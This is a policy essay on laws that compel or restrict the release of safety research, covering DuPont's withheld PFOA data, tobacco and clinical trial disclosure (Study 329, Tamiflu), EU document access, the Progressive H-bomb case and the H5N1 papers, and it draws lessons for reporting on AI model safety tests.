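Permission to publish does not guarantee publication either. According to PEER, a group that represents environmental employees, EPA stopped posting the reports in early 2019, both in its public database and in an internal one that its scientists could easily search. The change affected about 1,240 reports. The Intercept (2021) reported that close observers of the industry thought company pressure was the likely reason. EPA now posts non-confidential notices automatically, but its staff had fallen far behind in reading them. In October 2025 the agency announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices and flagged 920 of them as high interest (EPA, 2025).

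### What DuPont found

Starting in 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical also known as C8, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. It bought the chemical from another manufacturer, 3M. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005) is the fullest account of EPA's case against DuPont. In this memo, EPA's head of enforcement asked the agency's appeals board to approve a settlement. The memo and its attached complaint give EPA's side. ENR reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability".

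In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA might cause birth defects in rats, because researchers had seen eye damage in some rat pups, a finding that later studies could not reproduce. DuPont measured PFOA in the blood of eight pregnant employees. A company document from that May records 78 parts per billion in one woman's blood and 55 in her baby's umbilical cord. This was the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta in humans. In March 1982, DuPont told EPA that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats but did not mention the results from its employees.

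DuPont also tested the local drinking water, and in 1984 it found PFOA in the public supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Lubeck's tap water contained 1.9 parts per billion in 1987 and 3.8 in May 1991. In June 1991 DuPont set its own safety guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion. By then it had bought Lubeck's old wells, and the town had new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. Later that month DuPont measured 2.4 parts per billion in one of the new wells.

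DuPont did not report these measurements to EPA. It did tell EPA's waste programme, in a 1990 document, that Lubeck's wells contained the chemical and that it was buying them. EPA thought this gave the impression that the problem was over. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" on PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 blood results out of its answer. In January 2000 a DuPont lawyer told General Electric that the company had considered whether PFOA in the environment was reportable under section 8(e) and had decided it was not.

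DuPont had to give its documents to the lawyers suing it over contaminated water, and in March 2001 one of the lawyers, Robert Bilott, sent copies to EPA. EPA received the blood results nearly twenty years late, and might never have seen them without the lawsuit.

EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. That September, Bilott sent the agency blood tests from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. During settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three unreported rat studies from 1997. EPA ultimately alleged eight violations, seven of section 8(e) and one of the waste permit.

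### Could the penalty deter anyone?

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. The company also agreed to spend $5 million on research into whether its products break down into PFOA and $1.25 million on chemistry teaching in local schools.

The maximum fine for withholding the pregnancy data alone was $183.8 million, because the law allowed $25,000 or more for each day DuPont failed to report it. Nakayama gives several reasons for settling for so much less, and the legal risks were real. No judge had ever imposed the full daily fine under section 8(e). A judge who thought the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work might have divided the maximum by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. A judge who counted only the last five years would have left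 $16.6 million, and one who applied the time limit strictly might have dismissed the charge. DuPont was also ready to argue that the human data merely confirmed the rat data it had already reported. That is a weak excuse, since a regulator deciding whether a chemical threatens babies will care more about evidence from humans than from rats.

Nakayama believed the settlement would significantly deter violations, and noted that companies had sent in significantly more information since July 2004. This is decent evidence that enforcement works, but the increase came before the settlement, when companies were reacting to a complaint that could have cost DuPont well over $100 million. After the settlement, they knew that DuPont had resolved the whole case for less than 6% of the maximum penalty on one charge.

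The penalty comes to about $1,400 for each day of the nearly twenty years that EPA went without the blood results. EPA calculated that DuPont had gained much less than $10.25 million by not reporting. That is plausible if the gain is only the cost of writing reports, but DuPont also avoided years of questions from regulators and possible lawsuits from its neighbours. For a company that thinks it has a one in ten chance of being found out, a $10.25 million penalty has an expected cost of only about $1 million. The penalty was probably too small to deter a company of DuPont's size much by itself. The Center for Public Integrity later pointed out that the Energy Department had funded a DuPont-led biofuel project with $8.9 million, nearly as much as the fine.

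### An amnesty for old studies

EPA had tried a gentler approach in 1991, after companies complained that the threat of very high fines discouraged them from searching their old files for studies they should have reported. It offered fixed penalties of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, with a cap of $1 million per company. A company reporting only late animal studies would reach the cap at the 167th and pay nothing more for the rest.

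It worked well. According to an earlier edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, 123 companies took part and EPA received about 10,500 submissions, more than half of all the section 8(e) notices it received between 1977 and late 2013. Companies had therefore failed to report thousands of reportable studies, so the duty to report had worked badly for its first fourteen years.

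DuPont was one of the 123 companies, but it did not hand over the 1981 blood results, which would have cost it at most $15,000. An amnesty seems to work on companies that were careless or unsure of the rules, but it is less useful against a company that has decided a finding is not reportable. This amnesty also weakened EPA's later case. While running it, EPA suspended part of its guidance on environmental contamination, and DuPont claimed that EPA had waived enforcement for DuPont's water measurements. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the paperwork. A new AI reporting law could reasonably offer an amnesty for old hazard findings, but it should keep the rules for new findings clear while the amnesty runs.

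### Tobacco companies' internal research

Section 8(e) leaves the company to decide which findings are alarming enough to report, but American tobacco law requires companies to submit reassuring findings as well. According to the FDA, the 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act requires manufacturers and importers to submit all documents developed after 22 June 2009 that relate to the "health, toxicological, behavioral, or physiologic effects" of their current or future products. Under a similar rule, DuPont would have had to submit its blood results whether or not it believed they showed a substantial risk.

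The act also lets FDA request research on whether technology known to the company could make its products less harmful. It therefore covers safety methods as well as hazard findings, but companies only have to submit the research to FDA, and trade secrets remain confidential. The disadvantage is volume, since an agency that took years to read 3,000 chemical notices would struggle to review every health-related document from a large industry.

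The public got the tobacco industry's older research through lawsuits. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the tobacco companies to open millions of pages of internal files, including their own research on nicotine and disease. A settlement with 46 other states later that year required them to put documents online. Because the companies had agreed to the release, they could not claim it was a taking, as they were then claiming about the Massachusetts ingredient law. But the files came out decades too late to help many smokers.

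### The incentive not to test

Section 8(e) covers information a company already has and does not require it to look for more, so a company can comply by never testing anything. EPA does say that "known" information includes what a prudent person in the same position could be expected to know, and that intentional avoidance is no excuse. This would probably cover a manager who refused to open a report. It is much harder to apply to an experiment that nobody ran, because there are always more experiments a company could have run.

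In this invented example, an AI developer called Rowan is deciding whether to test a new model for the ability to help people make poisons. The test costs $1 million, and Rowan thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious hazard. If the test finds the hazard, Rowan will fix it for $10 million. If Rowan skips the test and the hazard exists, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs Rowan $200 million in damages.

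With no duty to report, testing costs Rowan an average of $3 million ($1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of a $10 million repair). Skipping the test costs an average of $4 million (20% of 10% of $200 million), so Rowan runs the test.

Now suppose the law requires Rowan to report any hazard it finds, and reporting one would cost it another $15 million in delays, lost customers and legal fees. The average cost of testing rises to $6 million, while skipping still costs $4 million. Rowan therefore skips the test and any hazard goes unfixed, which leaves the public worse off than it was without the law.

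Finally, suppose the law also requires the test and fines a developer $5 million for releasing a model without it. Skipping the test now costs Rowan $9 million, so Rowan runs it.

| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of skipping | Rowan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $3 million | $4 million | Test |
| Duty to report | $6 million | $4 million | Skip |
| Duty to report and to test | $6 million | $9 million | Test |

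The fine for skipping the test can be fairly small because a regulator can easily see that a report is missing. A hidden result is much harder to detect. If Rowan ran the test and hid a bad result, it would save the $15 million cost of reporting. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to make hiding the result unprofitable. It would be simpler to have an outside laboratory run the test and send the result directly to the regulator. The regulator would also need to specify the test, because otherwise Rowan could choose one that its model was sure to pass.

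Rowan would also test voluntarily if confidential submission and protection from fines cut the cost of reporting below $5 million, or if courts awarded damages of more than $300 million for disasters caused by untested models.

It is unclear how often the duty to report has discouraged testing. By December 2025 EPA had received 25,222 notices under section 8(e), so companies kept running tests that might produce bad news. But nobody can count the tests they decided against, and other laws may have required some of the tests they ran. Nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies, and EPA says this is mainly because toxicity testing is expensive. That expense alone could explain why a lot of research was never done.

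TSCA let EPA require tests from the start, but GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that the law generally put the costly and time-consuming burden of obtaining data on EPA. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use by 1991, and EPA had received test results for only 22, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991). An AI law that made a regulator justify each test separately would probably produce few results too. A standing rule requiring developers to test every new model before release would put the burden on them instead.

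Publicity has sometimes led to safety testing faster than regulation has. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund published a study showing that most of the chemicals Americans used in very large volumes lacked basic public health data. EPA and the chemical manufacturers' association confirmed the finding and helped design a voluntary programme to test 2,800 chemicals in five years instead of the 40 previously expected, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* describes. AI developers could similarly be required to publish a list of the standard safety tests they have not run. A developer could then no longer avoid disclosing a hazard by not testing for it, because customers and journalists would see that the test was missing.

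## Drug trials and the publication of company data

Drug companies submit far more research to governments than chemical companies do. To sell a new medicine, a company has to run trials and give the regulator a *clinical study report* on each one, the most complete record of how it planned and ran the trial and what it found. Companies and regulators have historically kept these reports confidential, a practice that *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) criticizes. The best evidence on what the public gains from seeing reports the regulator already has comes from an antidepressant and a flu drug.

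### Paroxetine and Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. In Study 329, researchers randomly assigned 275 adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 article in a child psychiatry journal reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

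The company was less optimistic in private. An internal memo, later leaked to the press, recommended managing the release of the results to limit the commercial damage. After a merger, the company, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), told the FDA that the trial was negative. The FDA agreed and never approved paroxetine for adolescents. But American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and a doctor who looked up the evidence would have found the article, not the FDA's assessment.

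New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil-Related Suit* reports that the suit accused GSK of conducting at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents and releasing only one. GSK called the charges unfounded, and its spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already shared the data through posters, letters to health professionals and meetings. Even if it had, a busy doctor is much less likely to see a conference poster than a journal article.

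GSK settled that August for $2.5 million without admitting it had broken the law. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required GSK to post a summary of every study it had completed since the merger that formed it in December 2000, and of earlier studies that could affect a doctor's judgement about a drug it was promoting. For drugs already on sale, GSK had to post new results within ten months of finishing a study. Its chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years, and the state could request raw data at random. A separate court order required GSK to release its full reports on paroxetine for depression in young people.

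This allowed Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) to assess the drug using all the trials GSK had sponsored in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. Earlier analyses of antidepressants had relied on trials submitted for a drug's first approval.

British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the drug regulator about safety issues in under-18s. They dropped the case because the law at the time was too weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

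### What the reanalysis found

In 2013 a group of researchers asked GSK whether it would correct the 2001 article. GSK said the article reflected the honestly held views of the people who wrote it. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the trial themselves in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They used the clinical study report, each patient's data and, after some negotiation, about 77,000 pages of forms that the trial's doctors had filled in.

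Depression scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, on a scale from 0 to 52. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and it was well short of the 4 points that the company had defined as clinically meaningful in its protocol, the plan it wrote before the trial. The 2001 article claimed success on four other measures, none of which appeared in the protocol.

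The reanalysis matched the efficacy figures in the company's internal report, so nobody seems to have altered the scores. The article misled readers by changing which scores counted, and they would need the original protocol to notice.

The two analyses differed more on harms:

| Source | Suicidal or self-injuring patients, paroxetine (of 93) | Same, placebo (of 87) | All adverse events, paroxetine | Same, placebo |
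|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 | 265 | 207 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 | 338 | 277 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 481 | 330 |

The ratio of paroxetine to placebo patients in the first two columns is about five to one in both the article and the reanalysis, so the imbalance was already visible in 2001. But the article mostly classed these events as "emotional lability", and few readers would guess that this could mean a suicide attempt.

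The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Its count of suicidal patients depends on judgement calls about a few cases and includes events that happened while patients were coming off the drug. The researchers checked the original forms for only 93 of the 275 patients, because GSK's remote viewing system was so slow that effectively one person had to do the work. One researcher had testified against GSK as an expert witness, and Le Noury and colleagues disclose that a law firm had paid another for analysis in a class action over the study. However, GSK approved the analysis plan in advance, and the researchers posted their data for others to check.

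The reanalysis also came more than a decade after British and American regulators had warned about suicidal behaviour in young people on antidepressants, and it did not quickly correct the record. The journal put its first warning on the original article in September 2025, by which time other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A lawyer sued to force a retraction, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

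### The Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) partly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and other complications. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, that belief depended on trials that had appeared only in a Roche-sponsored combined analysis. *Lack of transparency in clinical trials* reports that Colombia bought more than a million doses in 2009 for about $16 million, and that most of them expired unused. It adds that agencies around the world had recommended the drug without reviewing the full dataset.

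Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar tried and failed to get the full reports from Roche. By 2014 a team that included all three had 107 reports from Roche, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and GSK, which makes a similar drug. Their review for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*).

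In adults, the drug cut the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Admission rates in the treated and untreated groups differed by 0.15 percentage points, although the data could not exclude a difference of nearly one point. The drug reduced self-reported pneumonia by one percentage point, but the five trials that recorded the diagnosis in more detail showed no significant reduction. It increased nausea by 3.7 points and vomiting by 4.6. Taken as a preventive, it reduced the risk of symptomatic flu by 3 points for individuals and 13.6 points within households.

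The reviewers concluded that the trials couldn't settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications, since none had defined pneumonia properly. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* accepts that the benefit for healthy people is at most about a day. But it cites observational studies in which severely ill patients who took the drug were less likely to die, and it still recommends stockpiles. Such studies are weaker evidence than randomised trials, because the patients who got the drug may have differed in other ways. Even so, stockpiling could be a reasonable bet for a government that knows how uncertain the evidence is. Before the full reports came out, however, governments were paying for a benefit they thought the trials had established.

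### Posting results in the United States

Selective reporting goes well beyond these two drugs. Pink Sheet, the trade newsletter that published *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* (2004), later summarised a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of antidepressant trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable. The vast majority of those trials either never appeared in a journal or appeared in a way that conveyed a positive outcome. Such reporting may still be happening. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy (2026) draws on hundreds of pages of FDA documents to argue that a leading psychiatry journal published a failed trial of a newer antidepressant as a clear success.

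Congress responded to this problem in 2007 with a law that makes sponsors register most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results there. Results are due within one year of the trial's primary completion date, which is roughly when sponsors collect the last measurement of the main outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that sponsors must post negative as well as positive results, even if the product never reaches the market. The law exempts the earliest trials, known as Phase 1.

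Compliance is mediocre. FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule have no results on the site. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a year's delay could cost $3.65 million. The agency rarely comes close to imposing a fine. By late April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only 8 formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). That is about one formal notice for every 375 trials in the March reminders.

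FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold say that in their experience, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Each explanation is probably right for some trials. Some of the overdue trials were publicly funded, and universities have no share price to protect. But an incomplete record misinforms doctors whatever the cause, so an AI law should probably require a named person to be responsible for each report and set fines that the regulator is willing to impose.

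The FDA can estimate how many trial results are missing only because sponsors have to register their trials. If AI developers had to publish test results but did not have to register the tests, nobody outside the companies could calculate a similar figure.

### The European test

The EMA, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, publishes clinical reports as well as summaries. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it posts the reports that companies submit for approval once it has decided on the application. It first removes commercially confidential passages and details that could identify patients. This takes a lot of staff time, and the agency suspended most publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam. Publication resumed in stages from 2023.

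*Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German study of how well different documents covered 12 items that a reader needs to evaluate a trial, such as its main outcome and its adverse events. Full study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51%, and journal articles on 46%. A law that required only summaries might therefore leave outside experts without much of the information they need.

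Anyone can also request documents from the EMA under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. The agency must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health sued to stop the EMA from releasing trial and toxicology reports, arguing that the agency should presume such reports entirely confidential.

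The EU's highest court ruled against both in January 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an agency may presume that a report is confidential but does not have to. If the agency examines the report passage by passage, as the EMA had done, the company must explain before the agency decides how releasing specific information would harm it in a concrete and reasonably foreseeable way. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, points out that the Court's own Advocate General had recommended the opposite result.

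Under the European test, an AI developer that objected to the release of a 200-page safety report could not simply mark the whole report confidential. It might identify the six pages describing how it built its test questions and explain how a competitor could copy them. The agency could then redact those pages and release the rest. The European test first establishes whether there is a secret worth protecting, while American takings law mostly concerns what the government owes an owner whose secret it publishes.

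Even if a company proves harm, the regulation allows disclosure when the public interest is strong enough. The 2020 rulings give little guidance on how strong it must be. PTC complained that the EMA had not weighed the public interest against the company's own, but the Court held that the agency had no duty to do so because PTC had not shown that its commercial interests were at risk, according to Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P*.

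International trade law has a similar exception. Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, covers undisclosed test data that governments require before approving medicines and farm chemicals with new active ingredients. If the data took considerable effort to produce, governments must keep them secret "except where necessary to protect the public", or unless they take steps to protect the data from unfair commercial use. A government that stops competitors from exploiting the data can therefore publish them without proving that publication is necessary. Article 39.3 doesn't cover AI models, but the same two exceptions would work well in an AI law. The law would need to define "necessary", because a company could always argue that a short official warning would have been enough.

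### Competitors, amateurs and patients

Companies worry that competitors will use published trial data to get their own products approved. The concern is plausible, since another drug company requested PTC's report. But PTC had a strong incentive to show the court how a competitor could use the report, and it did not identify a single damaging passage, even in the witness statements it submitted late. Regulators can also bar competitors from relying on the data for some years, as EPA does with pesticides. On the evidence from these cases, the objection justifies redacting some passages and restricting how competitors use the data, but not keeping whole reports secret.

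Another worry is that outsiders will misread the data and either frighten patients away from a good drug or promote a bad one. The reanalysis of Study 329 involved debatable judgements by people with a stake in the argument, and the Tamiflu review did not persuade everyone. But the company that ran a trial has a larger stake than almost anyone. When an outside analysis is wrong, other researchers can find the mistake if they have the same data. The main risk is that, before they find it, a frightening headline might lead someone to stop taking a drug they need.

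Patient privacy is a stronger objection to releasing trial data. The forms from Study 329 recorded the mental health of teenagers, who might have been identifiable even with their names removed. GSK let approved researchers read the forms through a secure system but not download them. This protected the patients, but it also meant the researchers could check only a third of the forms.

### From drug trials to AI tests

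An AI developer that tests its own model likewise usually decides which results to emphasise, and it would rather the model looked safe. A regulator that receives the full results in confidence may keep a dangerous model off the market, just as the FDA declined to approve paroxetine for adolescents. But businesses and hospitals choosing among models would still rely on what the developer told them.

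AI tests are much less standardised than drug trials. The researchers who reopened Study 329 had a recognised depression scale, a placebo group and a protocol written before the results. A developer testing whether its model helps beginners make a weapon chooses the questions, the comparison group and how many attempts the model gets, and each choice can change the result. This is partly why the analyst who reviewed OpenAI's tests of o1-preview could not tell whether the model was "high risk". Publishing more material would not have helped much if OpenAI had never decided what result would count as high risk.

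Registration may therefore be the most useful practice to copy. Before running a test, a developer could record that the model fails if beginners who use it complete 20% more of a laboratory task than beginners with a search engine. If the result was 25% and the developer reported only that the model refused most dangerous requests, anyone could see that it had switched measures. Registration would also discourage a developer from running a test five times and publishing only the best result.

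AI developers would have to publish results sooner than drug companies do. A year's delay is tolerable for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades, but a developer might replace a model before its results were due. But outsiders can test a released model for far less than the cost of a drug trial. They need the company's data mainly for models it uses only internally, or for tests it ran with the safeguards switched off.

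Publishing AI safety tests also carries risks that publishing drug trials mostly does not. Transcripts from a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might contain information useful for making one, unlike the results of Study 329. Publishing the questions could spoil the test too, because a later model might learn the answers in training. A sensible rule would require developers to publish the test plan and outcome, and to give vetted researchers access to the transcripts on a secure system, preferably one faster than GSK's.

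## Nuclear secrets and bird flu research: controls on publication

Public safety has been a reason to make companies release research on pesticides, chemicals and medicines, but governments have also used it as a reason to withhold research. American officials have invoked it to stop a magazine from printing an article on nuclear secrets, and to ask scientists to leave the methods out of their bird flu papers. In both cases the government wanted to see the research but wanted almost nobody else to see it. If public safety can support an order to release research or to suppress it, a government has to explain why it needs one and not the other.

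### Secret from the moment it exists

In the United States, information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, made an exception for nuclear information by creating a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material that fuels them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data.

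Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapon designs, is secret without anyone having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government reads the act as covering even a design that a physicist works out alone at home, with no security clearance or public money. The act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

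The act also requires anyone who invents something useful for producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy to send the government a complete description within 180 days, unless they have already described it in a patent application. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in a nuclear weapon. Congress promised compensation to people whose existing weapons patents it revoked, and it let other inventors apply for an award if they had reported their discoveries. These rules were meant to confine the research. The pesticide law later combined compulsory submission with payment too, but in order to spread research among competitors.

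### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked this out from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued in March.

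The government argued that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs sooner, and that punishing the magazine afterwards could not undo the harm. It also argued that Morland's use of public sources was no defence, because facts that are harmless separately can become dangerous when combined. The magazine replied that the First Amendment almost never lets a court stop publication in advance. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

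Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial programme, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He also weighed the damage to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine against the risk that wrongly allowing the article would contribute to a nuclear war, in which the right to publish would matter little.

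If a judge weighs a possible annihilation against a certain loss of speech in this way, without asking how likely the annihilation is, speech will lose every time. The article's danger depended on how much it added to what a foreign weapons programme could already find out, and this turned out to be less than the government had suggested. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with closely related material on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator. A small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day.

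*The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. An appeals court had heard arguments a few days before the case collapsed, but it never ruled. So no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule can stop private citizens from publishing what they worked out for themselves.

Cabinet secretaries also revealed that Morland was broadly right when they swore under oath in the lawsuit that his article was dangerous. A foreign scientist might otherwise have taken it for an amateur's guess. A regulator that publicly objects to the release of an AI company's research would likewise signal that the research is credible and dangerous, so it needs a way to object in private.

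### Two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether that could change. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Such work is called *dual-use research* because it has legitimate uses but its results could also do serious harm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

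The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to get the full papers to scientists with a good reason to read them.

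Nobody managed to build such a system. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified in dozens of countries, and then stop them from passing the papers on. Export law was another obstacle, because American controls exempt basic research that scientists publish openly, and withholding part of a paper can bring that part under the controls. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) warns that restricting publication may have this effect.

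The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012. The participants included the two lead researchers, the journals, funders and officials from countries that had supplied virus samples. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Laboratories in countries with outbreaks could use the details to check whether viruses in local poultry were changing dangerously. Many participants were flu specialists, who had professional reasons to prefer publication, but they were right that redaction would not work unless someone could distribute what the journals cut.

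The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further changes. It cited new evidence that the details could improve surveillance, and it no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, a list of official documents on the board's website. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

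The board reversed itself in about four months, although the underlying experiments had not changed. Better evidence and clearer papers explain part of the reversal. The lack of a workable middle option probably explains much of the rest. In December the board could imagine sharing the details with a limited group, but by March the only realistic options were to publish them or withhold them entirely.

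Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending the paper to an American journal would be an export under the European Union's rules on dual-use goods and technology. He applied for a licence under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court to establish that he had never needed it. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a district court held that neither exemption covered the paper. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment because the government had granted the licence and Erasmus no longer had anything at stake. The ruling left open whether scientists need permission to publish such a paper.

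### American rules since 2012

The 2012 policy came out on the day the board's second meeting began. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson 2012), an NIH official's presentation of the policy to universities, used the bird flu research as its case study. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Agencies had to search the research they funded for projects that fitted both lists. They then assessed the risks and worked out a plan with the researchers. The plan could specify what the researchers would publish, when, and how widely they would distribute it.

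If a plan could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw its funding. In a 1985 directive quoted by the National Academies, President Reagan stated that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". American policy has therefore treated classification as the proper way to make research secret. Lesser restrictions have depended on grant conditions or the researchers' agreement.

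A companion policy in 2014 made institutions review their own research too. In *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy explains that institutions know best what goes on in their laboratories.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these rules and covered more pathogens. A scientist planning an experiment that the policy might cover had to notify the funding agency and their institution. A committee at the institution weighed the risks and benefits and drafted a plan for "the conduct and communication of research", and the experiment could not begin until the agency approved the plan. If the work unexpectedly became dangerous, the scientist had to stop and notify the agency and the institution again.

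That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that directed the White House's science office to revise or replace it. The order also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could seriously harm society. Two days later, NIH announced that it would take no new applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 18 June, NIH gave every institution it funded until the end of the month to search its projects and report any that qualified (Elliott 2025), which left large universities very little time to review their whole portfolios.

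The order called for a new policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a single review body. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal might qualify, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report this, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

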